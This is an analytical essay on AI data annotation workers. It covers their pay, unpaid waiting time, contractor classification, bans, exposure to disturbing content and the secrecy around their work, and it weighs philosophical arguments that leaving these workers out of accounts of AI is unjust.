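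Mercor told the contractors that Nova would offer steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 an hour would have to work about 39 hours at $16 to earn as much. Mercor could offer this rate because it treats its workers as independent contractors. In California, the minimum wage for employees was $16.50 an hour in 2025.

Workers have challenged their status as contractors in court. In May 2025 a contractor sued Surge AI in California, alleging that it had misclassified annotators as independent contractors and so avoided paying them for all their time. Former workers had already brought similar claims against Scale AI. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work.

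A company that sells annotation will struggle to argue that annotation is outside its usual business. It may reply that it runs a marketplace where workers choose their own hours, but tests, monitoring software and detailed instructions count against that. The argument that a worker has an independent trade is more plausible for a lawyer with a practice than for someone who annotates because they lost their last job, so a ruling could matter most to the lowest-paid workers.

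### When Meta's engineers had to label data

In 2026 Meta drafted elite engineers into labelling data, which became an unplanned test of whether annotation had gained prestige. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt by June. Even the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". The engineers probably kept their salaries, in which case low pay cannot explain the anger.

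The engineers had other reasons to be angry, however. The Straits Times reports in *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) that Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that spring and moved another 7,000 employees. Engineers might also resent being forced to move even to a prestigious job. The revolt fits the view that labelling still has low status, but does not prove it. A better test would be whether engineers volunteer for annotation when a company offers the same pay and prospects as for work on models.

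The engineers had more power than contractors. To train AI, Meta had been collecting data on how its employees worked, but it paused the programme in June after they objected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Katya's monitoring software may have had a different purpose, such as checking her hours, but she had to accept it before she could start.

### Are models replacing annotators?

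Models can now label data, write training examples and learn from answers that software checks, so some people expect the question of annotators' standing to resolve itself. Machines have taken over part of the work. Scale AI said in 2021 that it once relied on people to recheck samples of labels and score the workers who made them. It had since built software that flags likely errors, such as two boxes around the same object, and begun to insert deliberate mistakes into finished tasks and score workers on whether they corrected them.

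Snorkel now uses models for much of its quality checking. 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026) describes a system that combines tens of thousands of experts with thousands of specialised models. The experts design the situations and the scoring criteria. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that builds simulated software for AI agents to practise in, and some researchers think such simulations could partly replace human feedback.

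| Type of task | What software or models can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | Suggest labels and flag likely errors | Settle unclear cases and write the rules |
| Writing code | Run the code and report whether it passes | Choose problems and decide what to test |
| Writing memos or advertisements | Mark answers against a rubric | Write the rubric and model answers |
| Using software over many steps | Practise in a simulation and record the result | Design realistic tasks and define success |

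Coding is the most revealing case because it has the best automatic checks, yet Snorkel sees the strongest demand for human-made data there. This suggests that the checks have not made people unnecessary. An automatic check saves someone from judging each answer, but a person must still decide which problems are worth setting and whether passing the check means the program does what a user wanted.

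The effect on total work depends on how many kinds of task developers want to cover. Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to write a rubric, and a model uses it to mark 10,000 memos. If a person needed ten minutes per memo, the rubric would save nearly 1,700 hours. Human work then grows only if developers keep asking for new rubrics. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that many tasks remain, since the public tests it counts cover only 924 of 18,797 tasks in American jobs, or about 5%. Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and the map leaves out private tests. But the true share would have to be many times higher before developers ran out of tasks.

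Mercor's growth also counts against the idea that annotation as a whole is disappearing, though revenue can rise while the number of workers falls. Automation doesn't explain every lost project either. When Mercor replaced Musen with Nova, it still wanted people to do similar work, but for less money. Synthetic data usually depends on people too, because the models that generate it have learned from human answers and ratings. The annotators who supplied those are one step further from the final product and even less likely to appear in its documentation.

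Individual workers can still lose out. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, Dzieza argues that the number of data workers may keep rising while each job lasts only until machines can imitate it. Expertise that takes years to acquire may be in demand from AI developers for only a few months. Routine reviewing seems most at risk, and that work might have taught less experienced annotators to write rubrics.

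### Who has gained?

Data and data companies have gained standing, but the people who work on data have gained only some. Dataset designers can now publish at a leading conference on nearly equal terms with people who build models. Founders of annotation companies have become billionaires. Specialists with scarce knowledge can command high rates, which supports the view that pay depends on how scarce a worker's skills are, not on contempt for data work itself. But these specialists still don't get credit for the models they help train, and many have no more job security than annotators who draw boxes around objects in images.

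Mercor's plans suggest that the gap between companies and workers may widen. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56% by 2030, as 茄子 reports. Direct costs would then fall from 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44. If contractors' pay remains most of that cost, their share of revenue will shrink by about a third. Their total pay could still grow if revenue rises by more than half. A company that automates the dull parts of the work could also afford to pay experts more per hour, as Snorkel says it does. But companies don't have to raise pay when data becomes more valuable, and contractors who cannot find out who the client is or what it pays are in a weak position to bargain for more.

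## Does being hidden make the work worse?

Data workers in rich and poor countries report low pay, unpaid waiting, sudden loss of work, distressing material and poor career prospects. These conditions alone don't show that hiding the work made it worse, though critics often treat them as a result of the workers being hidden. Cleaners and farm labourers work in plain sight and often earn little too.

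### Who answered the surveys

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. People with a grievance are more likely to belong to such networks and to answer a union's questions, so the results may overstate how bad conditions are for the average American annotator.

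In Egypt, Raymond and colleagues posted their questionnaire as a paid task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. They received 639 complete responses in 2024 and also held ten small focus groups. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same method to compare 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela.

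Recruiting through a platform reaches contented workers as well as angry ones, but it misses people whom the platform has banned. It also favours people who spend long hours online. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers use a platform for 40 hours a week and the other 80 use it for five. If the chance of finding the survey rises in proportion to time online, the full-timers will supply

(20 × 40) ÷ (20 × 40 + 80 × 5) ≈ 67%

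of the answers, though they are only 20% of the workers. Keeping a survey open for months, as Raymond and colleagues did on Microworkers, should reduce this effect.

The most detailed research on Venezuela is by Julian Posada, a sociologist at Yale. Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on 38 interviews from 2021, mostly with Venezuelans, about three platforms that Posada calls Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating. Posada found most of the workers through groups on Facebook, Discord and similar sites, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who work in isolation. Venezuela is also an extreme case. According to Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), Posada chose it after a colleague noticed an unexplained amount of traffic from there to annotation sites.

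Some data workers have studied their own workplaces for a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. In *This is Capitalism* (2026), Luciana describes annotating language data in Spain for an outsourcing firm that serves Apple. She draws on several years in the job and on interviews with colleagues. As an insider, she knows which questions to ask, but she is also campaigning for change, so her account is better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

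### Pay and unpaid time

Suppose a task pays 10 cents and takes two minutes. A worker who moves straight from one task to the next completes 30 in an hour and earns $3. If the worker also spends 20 unpaid minutes looking for tasks for each paid hour, the $3 has to cover 80 minutes, and the real rate is

$3 ÷ (80/60) = $2.25 an hour.

The price of the task is the same, but the worker has lost a quarter of the apparent hourly wage.

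AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for time when there were no tasks. Someone with the median wage and hours who waited eight hours a week without pay would really earn

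(29 × $15) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ $11.76 an hour.

This is well above the federal minimum wage of $7.25, but below the $13.75 that applied in Missouri, where the search rater Kirn Gill lives. Only 22 respondents had calculated their own rate with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

Waiting is only one kind of unpaid time. Among the American respondents, 53% were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for work. A rater at Telus described being paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on contact with more than 200 data workers on four continents, reports that many in Europe and the United States also go unpaid for meetings and discussions with managers. Ephantus, a worker quoted by the Pulitzer Center, estimates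 that most recruits to the platform Mindrift are not paid for their first month's work.

The Egyptian respondents' monthly earnings from platforms were low largely because they worked few hours. They earned an average of $58.76 a month, about two-fifths of the national minimum wage, but the minimum wage is for a full-time job and they averaged only 12.3 hours a week. Their average hourly pay of $1.22 was slightly above the national average of $1.01. At that rate, 40 hours a week would bring in about $211 a month, more than the minimum wage.

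Few Egyptians seem able to get that much work. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, and only 4% had made more than $300. When Raymond and colleagues grouped respondents by how much their earnings varied over three months, the largest group had the most extreme swings. Too few hours and unpredictable income therefore seem to be bigger problems in Egypt than an hourly rate below what other jobs pay.

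In Venezuela, even very low pay for data work could be far better than a local wage. Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* reports that data workers there earned about $20 a week on average in 2021, while the minimum wage, by the workers' account, was around $1 a month. Workers did not keep all of their pay, because it passed through digital wallets and local currency traders, who took fees (Posada 2024, *Deeply Embedded Wages*).

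The income could also disappear quickly. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), a book extract, describes María and Rogelio, a couple who had lost their livelihoods in Colombia and returned to Venezuela during the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and labelled street scenes on an old school laptop until he had earned 18 cents. Rogelio, who had taught computer science, then made just over $2 on his first day.

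In December 2020 the family earned $20 in one day, mostly from a better-paid task, labelling objects in apartments. Early in 2021 that task disappeared and pay for the others fell sharply. By the summer the family could not earn the $5 a week that Hive required before it would pay out. They told Posada they were grateful for what the platforms had once provided, but could no longer live on the income.

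### Suspensions and bans

Among the American respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker at Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, lost access for supposedly breaking community guidelines and got what looked like an automated reply from support. The worker sent a farewell message to a favourite manager, who got the suspension reversed three months later. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason.

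All three platforms in Posada's interviews checked workers with images that the client had already labelled. If a worker's answer did not match, the software could ban the worker from the task without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. Even careful people are at risk under a strict version of this rule. Someone who matches the client's answer 99% of the time has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one mismatch in 100 test images. A platform that tolerated a few mismatches would ban far fewer good workers, but would also take longer to catch careless ones.

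When a platform expelled workers altogether, they lost any money they had not yet withdrawn. Mario, who was paid by the hour on Tasksource, asked a moderator why the platform had not counted the seven or eight hours he had worked one night. The moderator told him to wait for a solution, and by evening he had lost access to the group.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms justify their silence as a way to stop scammers. Fraud is a real problem. One of Posada's interviewees described a sale of ten Clickrating accounts for $100. The risk of fraud is a good reason to keep the details of fraud detection secret, but it does not justify refusing an appeal or withholding wages for work the client has accepted.

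### Disturbing material

Some annotators must look closely at things that most people would avoid. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, described zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them, with no mental health support. Alcides, a worker in Venezuela, avoided pornographic images because he shared a home with younger siblings, from whom the family had sometimes had to hide its computers.

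In the United States, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign. Sixty-two percent had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on this content.

Workers have sued Scale AI in the United States over traumatic content, among other complaints. The company told the news agency AFP that it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task whenever they choose, and offers an anonymous hotline. But workers who stop can lose income. A Telus rater who had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured said that anyone who refused sensitive content might find no other tasks available.

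These accounts are credible evidence of distress, but they cannot show how much of it the work caused. Neither the American nor the Egyptian researchers compared annotators' mental health with that of similar people in other jobs. Among the American respondents, 34% had a disability, and one said sensitive tasks worsened their existing post-traumatic stress. People whose health rules out other jobs may choose remote annotation, so some annotators were probably unwell before they started.

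### Dead-end jobs

The American respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three. Several told interviewers they saw no way to advance. One worker with a PhD had joined a project that recruited biology experts, but ended up doing the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. This worker was offered a promotion that would have increased the workload by more than the pay. Others were promised raises, then were among the first to lose their jobs.

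Some people take annotation jobs between other jobs or while they study, so short stays do not prove that the job doesn't lead to a better one. In Egypt, nearly half of respondents had another job. None of these studies followed workers after they left, which would be necessary to find out whether annotation helps or harms a career.

### What workers like about the job

Many of the American respondents wanted to stay in data work if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working at home and choosing their hours. One contractor on Google projects went back to working online after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or slept, because she could not afford childcare. Workers also made friends with colleagues they knew only online.

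European research has similar findings. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform workers. Many of them, such as migrants and people caring for relatives, were highly educated but had difficulty entering the ordinary labour market. In Tubaro and colleagues' survey of data workers in Brazil, almost two-thirds of the women had children in their care. The women earned slightly more than the men from data work, partly because they logged in more often for short periods.

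But flexibility has limits. Brazilian workers often had to start early in the morning to catch tasks released during their clients' working day. Only three of 42 disabled respondents in the American survey had an accommodation at work, such as adjusted duties or equipment.

An employer could offer home working and flexible hours without hiding anyone, so these are not advantages of secrecy. But some workers benefit from being hard to identify. Some Venezuelans use software that makes them appear to be in a neighbouring country, because they believe the tasks there pay better. Some Argentines earn dollars that they do not declare to the tax authorities.

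Stricter identity checks can also harm honest workers. Roberto, a Black Venezuelan, waited a month for Tasksource's payment provider to verify his photograph, while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada notes that the facial recognition software was less accurate for people with darker skin. Roberto needed the people running the platform to listen to him, which is different from needing them to know more about him.

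### How secrecy could make conditions worse

Workers who do not know who made a decision cannot easily challenge it. The Outlier suspension fits this explanation well, since the worker got nowhere with an anonymous support desk and returned only because a particular manager took an interest. But knowing the companies' names is not enough. Raters at GlobalLogic know who employs them and that the client is Google. AFP (2025) reported that almost 250 of them lost their jobs in September 2025 after several had complained about pay differences, though the timing does not prove retaliation.

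A clear legal relationship with an employer seems to help workers more than just knowing who the employer is. In the American survey, 56% of independent contractors were not paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. But employees have both an identifiable employer and stronger legal rights, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The sample also included only about 30 contractors, and their median wage was higher than that of part-time employees ($20.50 an hour compared with $14.60).

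Keeping workers apart could hold down their pay by making it harder for them to compare rates or refuse bad ones together, but this explanation doesn't fit Venezuela well. Tubaro and colleagues found that Venezuelans were more likely than workers of any other nationality in their sample to be in touch with other data workers, yet they had the lowest average earnings of the three countries compared. When Tasksource ended its hourly pay programme, workers in Facebook groups proposed a strike, but it never took place because too many of them depended on the platform.

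Contact with each other helped workers cope. According to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of online groups helped each other find suitable tasks and understand what clients wanted. Some of Posada's interviewees paid $3 to $5 a month to join private groups with bots that announced new tasks, a few of which were gone within seconds. A bot helps its user get a task first, but it does not create more tasks or make clients pay more. *Uninvited protagonists* (2025), a study of Spanish-speaking data workers, likewise found that their contacts supported resilience more than resistance.

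Contact between workers can also be risky. One Egyptian worker recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. If platforms punish collective complaints, pay may stay low even where workers know each other well.

Secrecy is linked more directly to careers. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that confidentiality agreements prevented workers from describing their jobs in detail, "which hurts resumes". An applicant who can write "checked medical answers for Google's Gemini" has more to show than one who can write only "rated text for a confidential client". But this is one worker's account, and annotation's low prestige might put employers off even if they knew every detail. Researchers could test the effect of secrecy by sending employers matched applications that differ only in whether they name the client.

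Secrecy may also protect companies from public criticism. In 2023 raters who worked on Google's search engine won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14, after a campaign backed by the Alphabet Workers Union. This suggests that pressure on a famous client can raise pay, though the effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of union organising.

Most of the Venezuelan workers in Posada's research did not know whom they were working for, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). Milagros Miceli told the Pulitzer Center that people who realise they work for Microsoft or Google will ask for more money. They probably would, but whether they got it would depend on how easily the client could replace them.

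### Crisis, competition and weak law

Posada, in *Platform Extractivism*, emphasizes economic crisis more than secrecy, arguing that platforms profited from instability and targeted vulnerable people. Pre-pandemic evidence also suggests that the crisis mattered. Between two surveys of workers on CrowdFlower, a microwork platform, the share of Venezuelan workers who spent more than 40 hours a week there rose from 9.6% to 19.5%. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) attributes the rise to changes in the country's economy.

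The comparison by Tubaro and colleagues is especially useful because most of their respondents used the same platform, Microworkers. The platform showed clients equally little about workers in all three countries, but the workers' situations differed greatly.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
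| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Average monthly earnings | $83 | $112 | $70 |

Argentines mostly used data work to supplement other income with dollars, and 55% saved what they earned. Venezuelans needed the money for food and other basics. The Brazilian survey took place later than most of the others, and a few high earners raise the averages. Even so, the platform's secrecy cannot explain why dependence on data work was more than twice as common in Venezuela as in Argentina.

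Pay for data work also varies by region. Tubaro and colleagues cite research for the International Labour Organization (the UN's labour agency) that found workers on the same international platforms earned an average of $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. They attribute the gap partly to stronger competition among workers in poorer countries and partly to clients who reserve better tasks for certain nationalities.

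In the second case, workers lose out because clients can see where they live. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) reports that one platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects. An Egyptian in one of Raymond and colleagues' focus groups believed that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Some workers might therefore earn more if clients didn't know their nationality.

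In March 2020 Scale AI launched Remotasks Plus, a programme that offered Venezuelans hourly wages, training and bonuses. It ended in April 2021, according to *How do platforms pay data workers?*. The workers were no more visible to the public when they had hourly pay than when they lost it, so their invisibility cannot by itself explain the loss. Invisibility may have made the cut easier, because few people outside Venezuela would have noticed.

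Labour law has a clearer effect on pay. In 2025 Telus paid Gill $14 an hour in Missouri, 25 cents above the state minimum, and Gill expected to lose the job when the minimum rose to $15. Egypt's 2025 labour law does not mention platform workers, which leaves them without a guaranteed minimum wage. Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation.

A minimum wage also has to be enforced. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites reports that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division earned less than the legal minimum. Luciana blames vague laws and weak enforcement for similar problems in Spain, where she says her employer illegally pays people different wages depending on the language they work in. Secrecy and weak law can reinforce each other, since a labour inspector cannot easily check a workplace spread across thousands of unlisted homes.

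Large clients can also push down pay by making suppliers compete. Luciana says Apple plays outsourcing firms off against each other to get lower prices. In the United States, a manager warned raters on Google projects to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the contract. The raters knew who the client was, but that gave them no power over the price.

### How much difference does secrecy make?

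A simple model of bargaining shows how these causes could work together. Let *a* be what a worker could earn elsewhere, *v* what an hour of the work is worth to the buyer, and *s* the share of the difference that the worker manages to obtain. The wage is then

w = a + s(v − a).

An economic crisis lowers *a*, the amount a worker could earn elsewhere. Secrecy could lower *s*, the worker's share of the work's value above *a*, because workers who do not know the client or its budget have less to bargain with. Suppose the work is worth $6 an hour, and greater openness would raise *s* from 10% to 30%. Pay for a worker who could earn $5 elsewhere would rise 4%, from $5.10 to $5.30. Pay for a worker who could earn only 50 cents elsewhere would more than double, from $1.05 to $2.15.

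These numbers are invented, but they show that secrecy could do the most damage where workers have the worst alternatives. Openness might still achieve little, because if thousands of people are waiting to do the same task, a buyer can replace anyone who asks for more, and *s* stays close to zero however much the workers know. Even if Hive had told María and Rogelio the name of every client, other Venezuelans would still have accepted the lower rates.

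Hidden work can still pay well when the skill is scarce, as with expert contractors. In 2025 Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists, while Remotasks, which Scale AI also owns, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours, according to Dawn. Scale says it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates, which is hard to reconcile with the Remotasks figure. Well-known employers can also pay very little. Melba, a retired employee of Venezuela's state oil company whom Posada interviewed, had a pension worth about $1 a month.

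On this evidence, secrecy contributes less to low pay than competition, crisis and weak law do. It is more likely to matter for unexplained bans and for careers, where the missing information is itself the problem. Even in a country with high unemployment, a platform could give a banned worker a reason and an appeal, or a departing worker a reference that describes the job.

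## Is the erasure of data workers an injustice?

There is only weak evidence that secrecy lowers data workers' pay, but leaving them out of accounts of AI could still be unjust. A researcher who publishes a colleague's idea without credit wrongs the colleague, even if the idea would never have earned either of them anything. Critics give several arguments that the omission is unjust, based on different views of what other people owe these workers.

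### Esteem for useful work

The German philosopher Axel Honneth built a theory of justice around recognition. Applied to data work, his argument runs:

1. People need others to value what they contribute, because it is hard to value one's own abilities if nobody else does.
2. A society that claims to reward achievement therefore owes esteem to people whose work others depend on.
3. AI developers and users depend on data workers, but accounts of AI leave them out.
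4. So these accounts deny data workers esteem that society owes them.

Mattias Iser's *Recognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Honneth separates esteem from respect. Everyone has a claim to respect simply as a person who can make decisions, but people earn esteem through particular achievements. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2025) applies Honneth's theory to annotators and content moderators. The research team, which included five organisers from the African Content Moderators Union, all with university degrees, reports that the workers want others to recognise their work as skilled and do not reject the work itself.

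Society probably does not owe esteem for every contribution. According to *Social bases of self-esteem*, a paper on Honneth and John Rawls, people have to deserve esteem, and judging whether they do takes effort. A scholar should read a colleague's book before praising it, but has no duty to read every book. Perhaps the only general duty is negative, such as not dismissing a book because of its writer's gender or ethnicity. By the same reasoning, nobody has to admire each of ImageNet's 49,000 labellers.

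A weaker claim survives this objection. The same paper distinguishes esteem from its "social basis", the publicly known facts that give others a reason to esteem someone. A company that forbids annotators to say what they worked on removes this basis, so even people who value the work can't connect it with the person who did it. The company could lift this ban whether or not it admires the annotators.

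Secrecy also conflicts with Honneth's account of fair work. In his essay *Trabalho e reconhecimento* ("Work and Recognition"), he argues that a fair organisation of work must provide a decent income and let workers understand their tasks as a contribution to the community. An annotator who rates text for an unnamed client under a code name may not know what the work contributes to.

Some workers' demands do not depend on esteem. The Kenyan annotator Ephantus Kanyugi, interviewed for WageIndicator's *S0 / A17 Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, presents the labellers' cause as a matter of "respect and human decency", which nobody has to earn by labelling well. *Expanding the Taxonomy of (Mis-)Recognition in the Economic Sphere* likewise argues that Honneth's account of the economy focuses too much on esteem, since employees also have claims based on respect and on needs,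 such as safety and the chance to develop their skills.

Some evidence also seems to conflict with Honneth's claim about self-worth. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, report that all the data workers they interviewed in Argentina were proud of their work, although they earned about $1.80 an hour and the public knew nothing about them. Their families and colleagues may have given them enough esteem.

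The American philosopher Nancy Fraser avoids this difficulty because her theory does not require psychological injury. In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser (2000) argues that misrecognition is a matter of status. Institutions wrong people when their rules and customs prevent those people from taking part in social life as equals, for example by treating them as inferior or "simply invisible".

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) use Fraser's theory to judge how chatbots depict social groups. They explain that taking part in society as an equal requires both enough material resources and institutions that do not systematically devalue certain kinds of people. A demand for recognition fails if meeting it would put someone else in a lower position, so white supremacists can't justify such a demand by saying that living alongside other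 groups injures their self-esteem.

Fraser's theory suits data work better than Honneth's because it explains why the same omission can be trivial for one worker and serious for another. The documentation names neither a hospital consultant nor a Mechanical Turk worker. But the consultant can negotiate with the client or leave, while the Mechanical Turk worker may have to accept an unexplained refusal to pay and so lacks equal standing. On this view, leaving out a worker's name is unjust when it is part of an arrangement that lets one side ignore the other.

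### Judgement without authority

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone specifically "in their capacity as a knower", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains. Miceli and Dinika, in *Data Workers' Inquiry*, speak of workers' "epistemic authority", their standing to say what their work involves and what matters about it. These ideas support the following argument:

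1. Developers treat annotators' judgements as correct when they train and score models.
2. The same annotators have no standing to question the categories they must use.
3. Relying on people's judgement while giving them no say over the questions wrongs them as knowers, unless there is a good reason for it.
4. So developers who have no good reason wrong their annotators.

The argument does not fit testimonial injustice, Fricker's best-known type of epistemic injustice, very well. Fricker describes it as receiving "a level of credibility reduced by prejudice". A requester who discards an answer because most other annotators disagree with it need not be prejudiced, and may know the worker only as an ID string. In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Perrine suggests that someone can be harmed as a knower without prejudice. If so, an indifferent requester could harm a worker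 in this way.

Two other concepts come closer to describing the erasure of data workers. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) defines epistemic objectification as treating a knower as a mere source of information, without a perspective or reasons of their own. It also describes contributory injustice, which occurs when others dismiss marginalised people's interpretations or force them into a dominant framework. An annotator who thinks a comment is sarcastic, but can choose only "abusive" or "acceptable", seems to face contributory injustice.

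Using people as sources of information is not always wrong. Pollsters offer a fixed list of answers, and doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. But a person who objects to a poll question can skip it without penalty, while an annotator who departs from the instructions may lose pay. Workers also tend to see requesters as better informed, according to *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021). Munir and colleagues add that workers have a financial incentive to give quick, generic answers that leave out context. Annotators may therefore keep what they know to themselves without anyone telling them to.

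Fixed categories do not wrong annotators when the task is to mark bicycles, because the client's need for consistent labels is a good enough reason to use them. The argument that they are unjust is convincing for tasks such as judging abuse, where annotators may know something that the client does not and have no safe way to report that a category fails. A "none of these" option and a comment box that does not affect pay would address much of the complaint. *The Data-Production Dispositif* goes further and proposes that requesters state the worldviews behind their instructions and treat workers as assets.

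A larger role would also mean harder work. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a study of "reflexive annotating", annotators reflected on how their own position affected their judgements. Some identified things they could not know, such as what it is like to have a disability. Others struggled to put intuitions into words or returned to painful memories. If a client demanded this kind of reflection for the same pay per task, the workers could fairly complain of epistemic exploitation, the term *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness* uses for overburdening marginalised people with epistemic labour.

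Some confidentiality agreements are easier to condemn. Miceli and Dinika describe a worker whose agreement prohibited her from explaining her job even to her psychotherapist. She had to say "I work for a call centre", and the counselling did not help. Her employer did not need her silence in therapy to keep labels consistent or to protect itself from competitors, and therapists have a duty of confidentiality.

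### Fair shares

Williams and Miceli argue that wages should depend on the nature of the work and the value it generates. Data workers help create the value of AI systems, so they deserve a share that reflects their contribution. If the public believes the value comes from the model alone, low pay for labelling looks natural and few people question how much the model's owners keep. Hiding the labour therefore helps the owners take more than their fair share.

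Williams and Miceli compare American contractors, who earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, with Kenyans who earned less than $2 for similar tasks. They reject as a myth the defence that $2 is fair in Kenya and that higher pay would disrupt the local economy. Lower prices could fully explain the gap only if goods in Kenya cost

2 ÷ 15 ≈ 13%

of what they cost in the United States, and Kenyan prices are well above that. But low wages are also a large part of the reason why clients hire there. Equal pay everywhere would be fairer to those who kept their jobs, and could leave others without one.

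The value a group of workers generates is also hard to measure. Suppose a model and its labels are worth $100 together and nothing apart. Removing either one loses the whole $100, so each side could claim all of it. A well-known rule by the economist Lloyd Shapley gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Here the developer would get $50 and the labellers would share the other $50. But this result treats all the labellers as a single party, and they rarely bargain collectively.

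Researchers could test the claim that hiding labour makes low pay look natural, because it concerns public opinion. They could tell half the participants in a study about a chatbot's annotators, then ask all of them to divide the chatbot's revenue among the people who made it. If both groups divided the money in the same way, this part of the argument would fail.

A living wage for data workers is easier to defend than a share of the value their labels add. According to *Expanding the Taxonomy*, Honneth holds that everyone can accept a market economy only if all who contribute to it earn enough for their basic needs. An employer can pay a living wage without calculating what each label added to the model.

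### Blame for biased labels

Miceli, Posada and Yang object that research on biased labels often puts the blame in the wrong place:

1. People deserve blame for a bad result only as far as they controlled it.
2. Clients set the categories and instructions, and workers who do not follow them risk losing their income.
3. Much research nevertheless treats labellers as a main source of bias.
4. So labellers take blame that belongs largely to clients.

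One example Miceli and colleagues give is a 2019 paper by Hube and colleagues, which argues that workers' extreme opinions can distort labels and proposes ways to reduce the effect. Miceli and colleagues also criticise *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely known template for documenting data, because it separates "dataset creators" from "dataset consumers". A developer who orders a custom dataset and writes the instructions is partly its designer, so the two roles can overlap.

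The fieldwork at labelling firms supports the claim about who sets the rules. The claim about blame needs more care, because "annotator bias" in a technical paper may be only a statistical pattern, which researchers can measure without accusing anyone. Some of these patterns do come from the annotators. But blame has practical consequences when managers refuse to pay for work that went wrong because of unclear instructions.

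Miceli and colleagues also claim that data never represents an absolute truth and is always biased. They do not need to go this far, and doing so weakens their case. An annotator who says that a category is wrong for a photograph implies that some labels describe it better than others.

The argument about blame also conflicts with the one about esteem. If labellers only follow orders, they deserve little blame for bad labels but also little credit for good ones. The conflict disappears if we assign credit and blame separately for each decision. A labeller deserves credit for spotting a barely visible cyclist and blame for carelessly marking a lamp post as one, but isn't responsible if the client's list has no category for people in wheelchairs.

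### Laws and ethics codes

Julian Posada told Hendrix that the first wave of AI ethics principles, published around 2018 by universities, companies and international organisations, rarely mentioned labour. When they did, they treated it as a question about the future of work. Posada argued in an early publication that this future had already arrived, because AI depended on workers.

The political argument starts from omissions of this kind. People who draft laws and ethics codes tend to protect the groups they have in mind. If AI seems to run without people, they will overlook data workers and leave them unprotected. This is unjust because people who write rules should consider everyone who has to live under them.

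Data workers would not be the first people whose work was not counted as labour, as Honneth shows in *Labour*. The public once accepted a narrow idea of labour as physically transforming an object into something to consume, and people repeatedly came into conflict in the 20th century over which other necessary activities should count. Comparing two chatbot answers at home does not fit that narrow idea either.

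Fraser allows for a separate, political injustice, in which decision-making procedures marginalise people who are neither poor nor despised. Leaving data workers out of decisions about AI could then be unjust even if it did not affect their pay.

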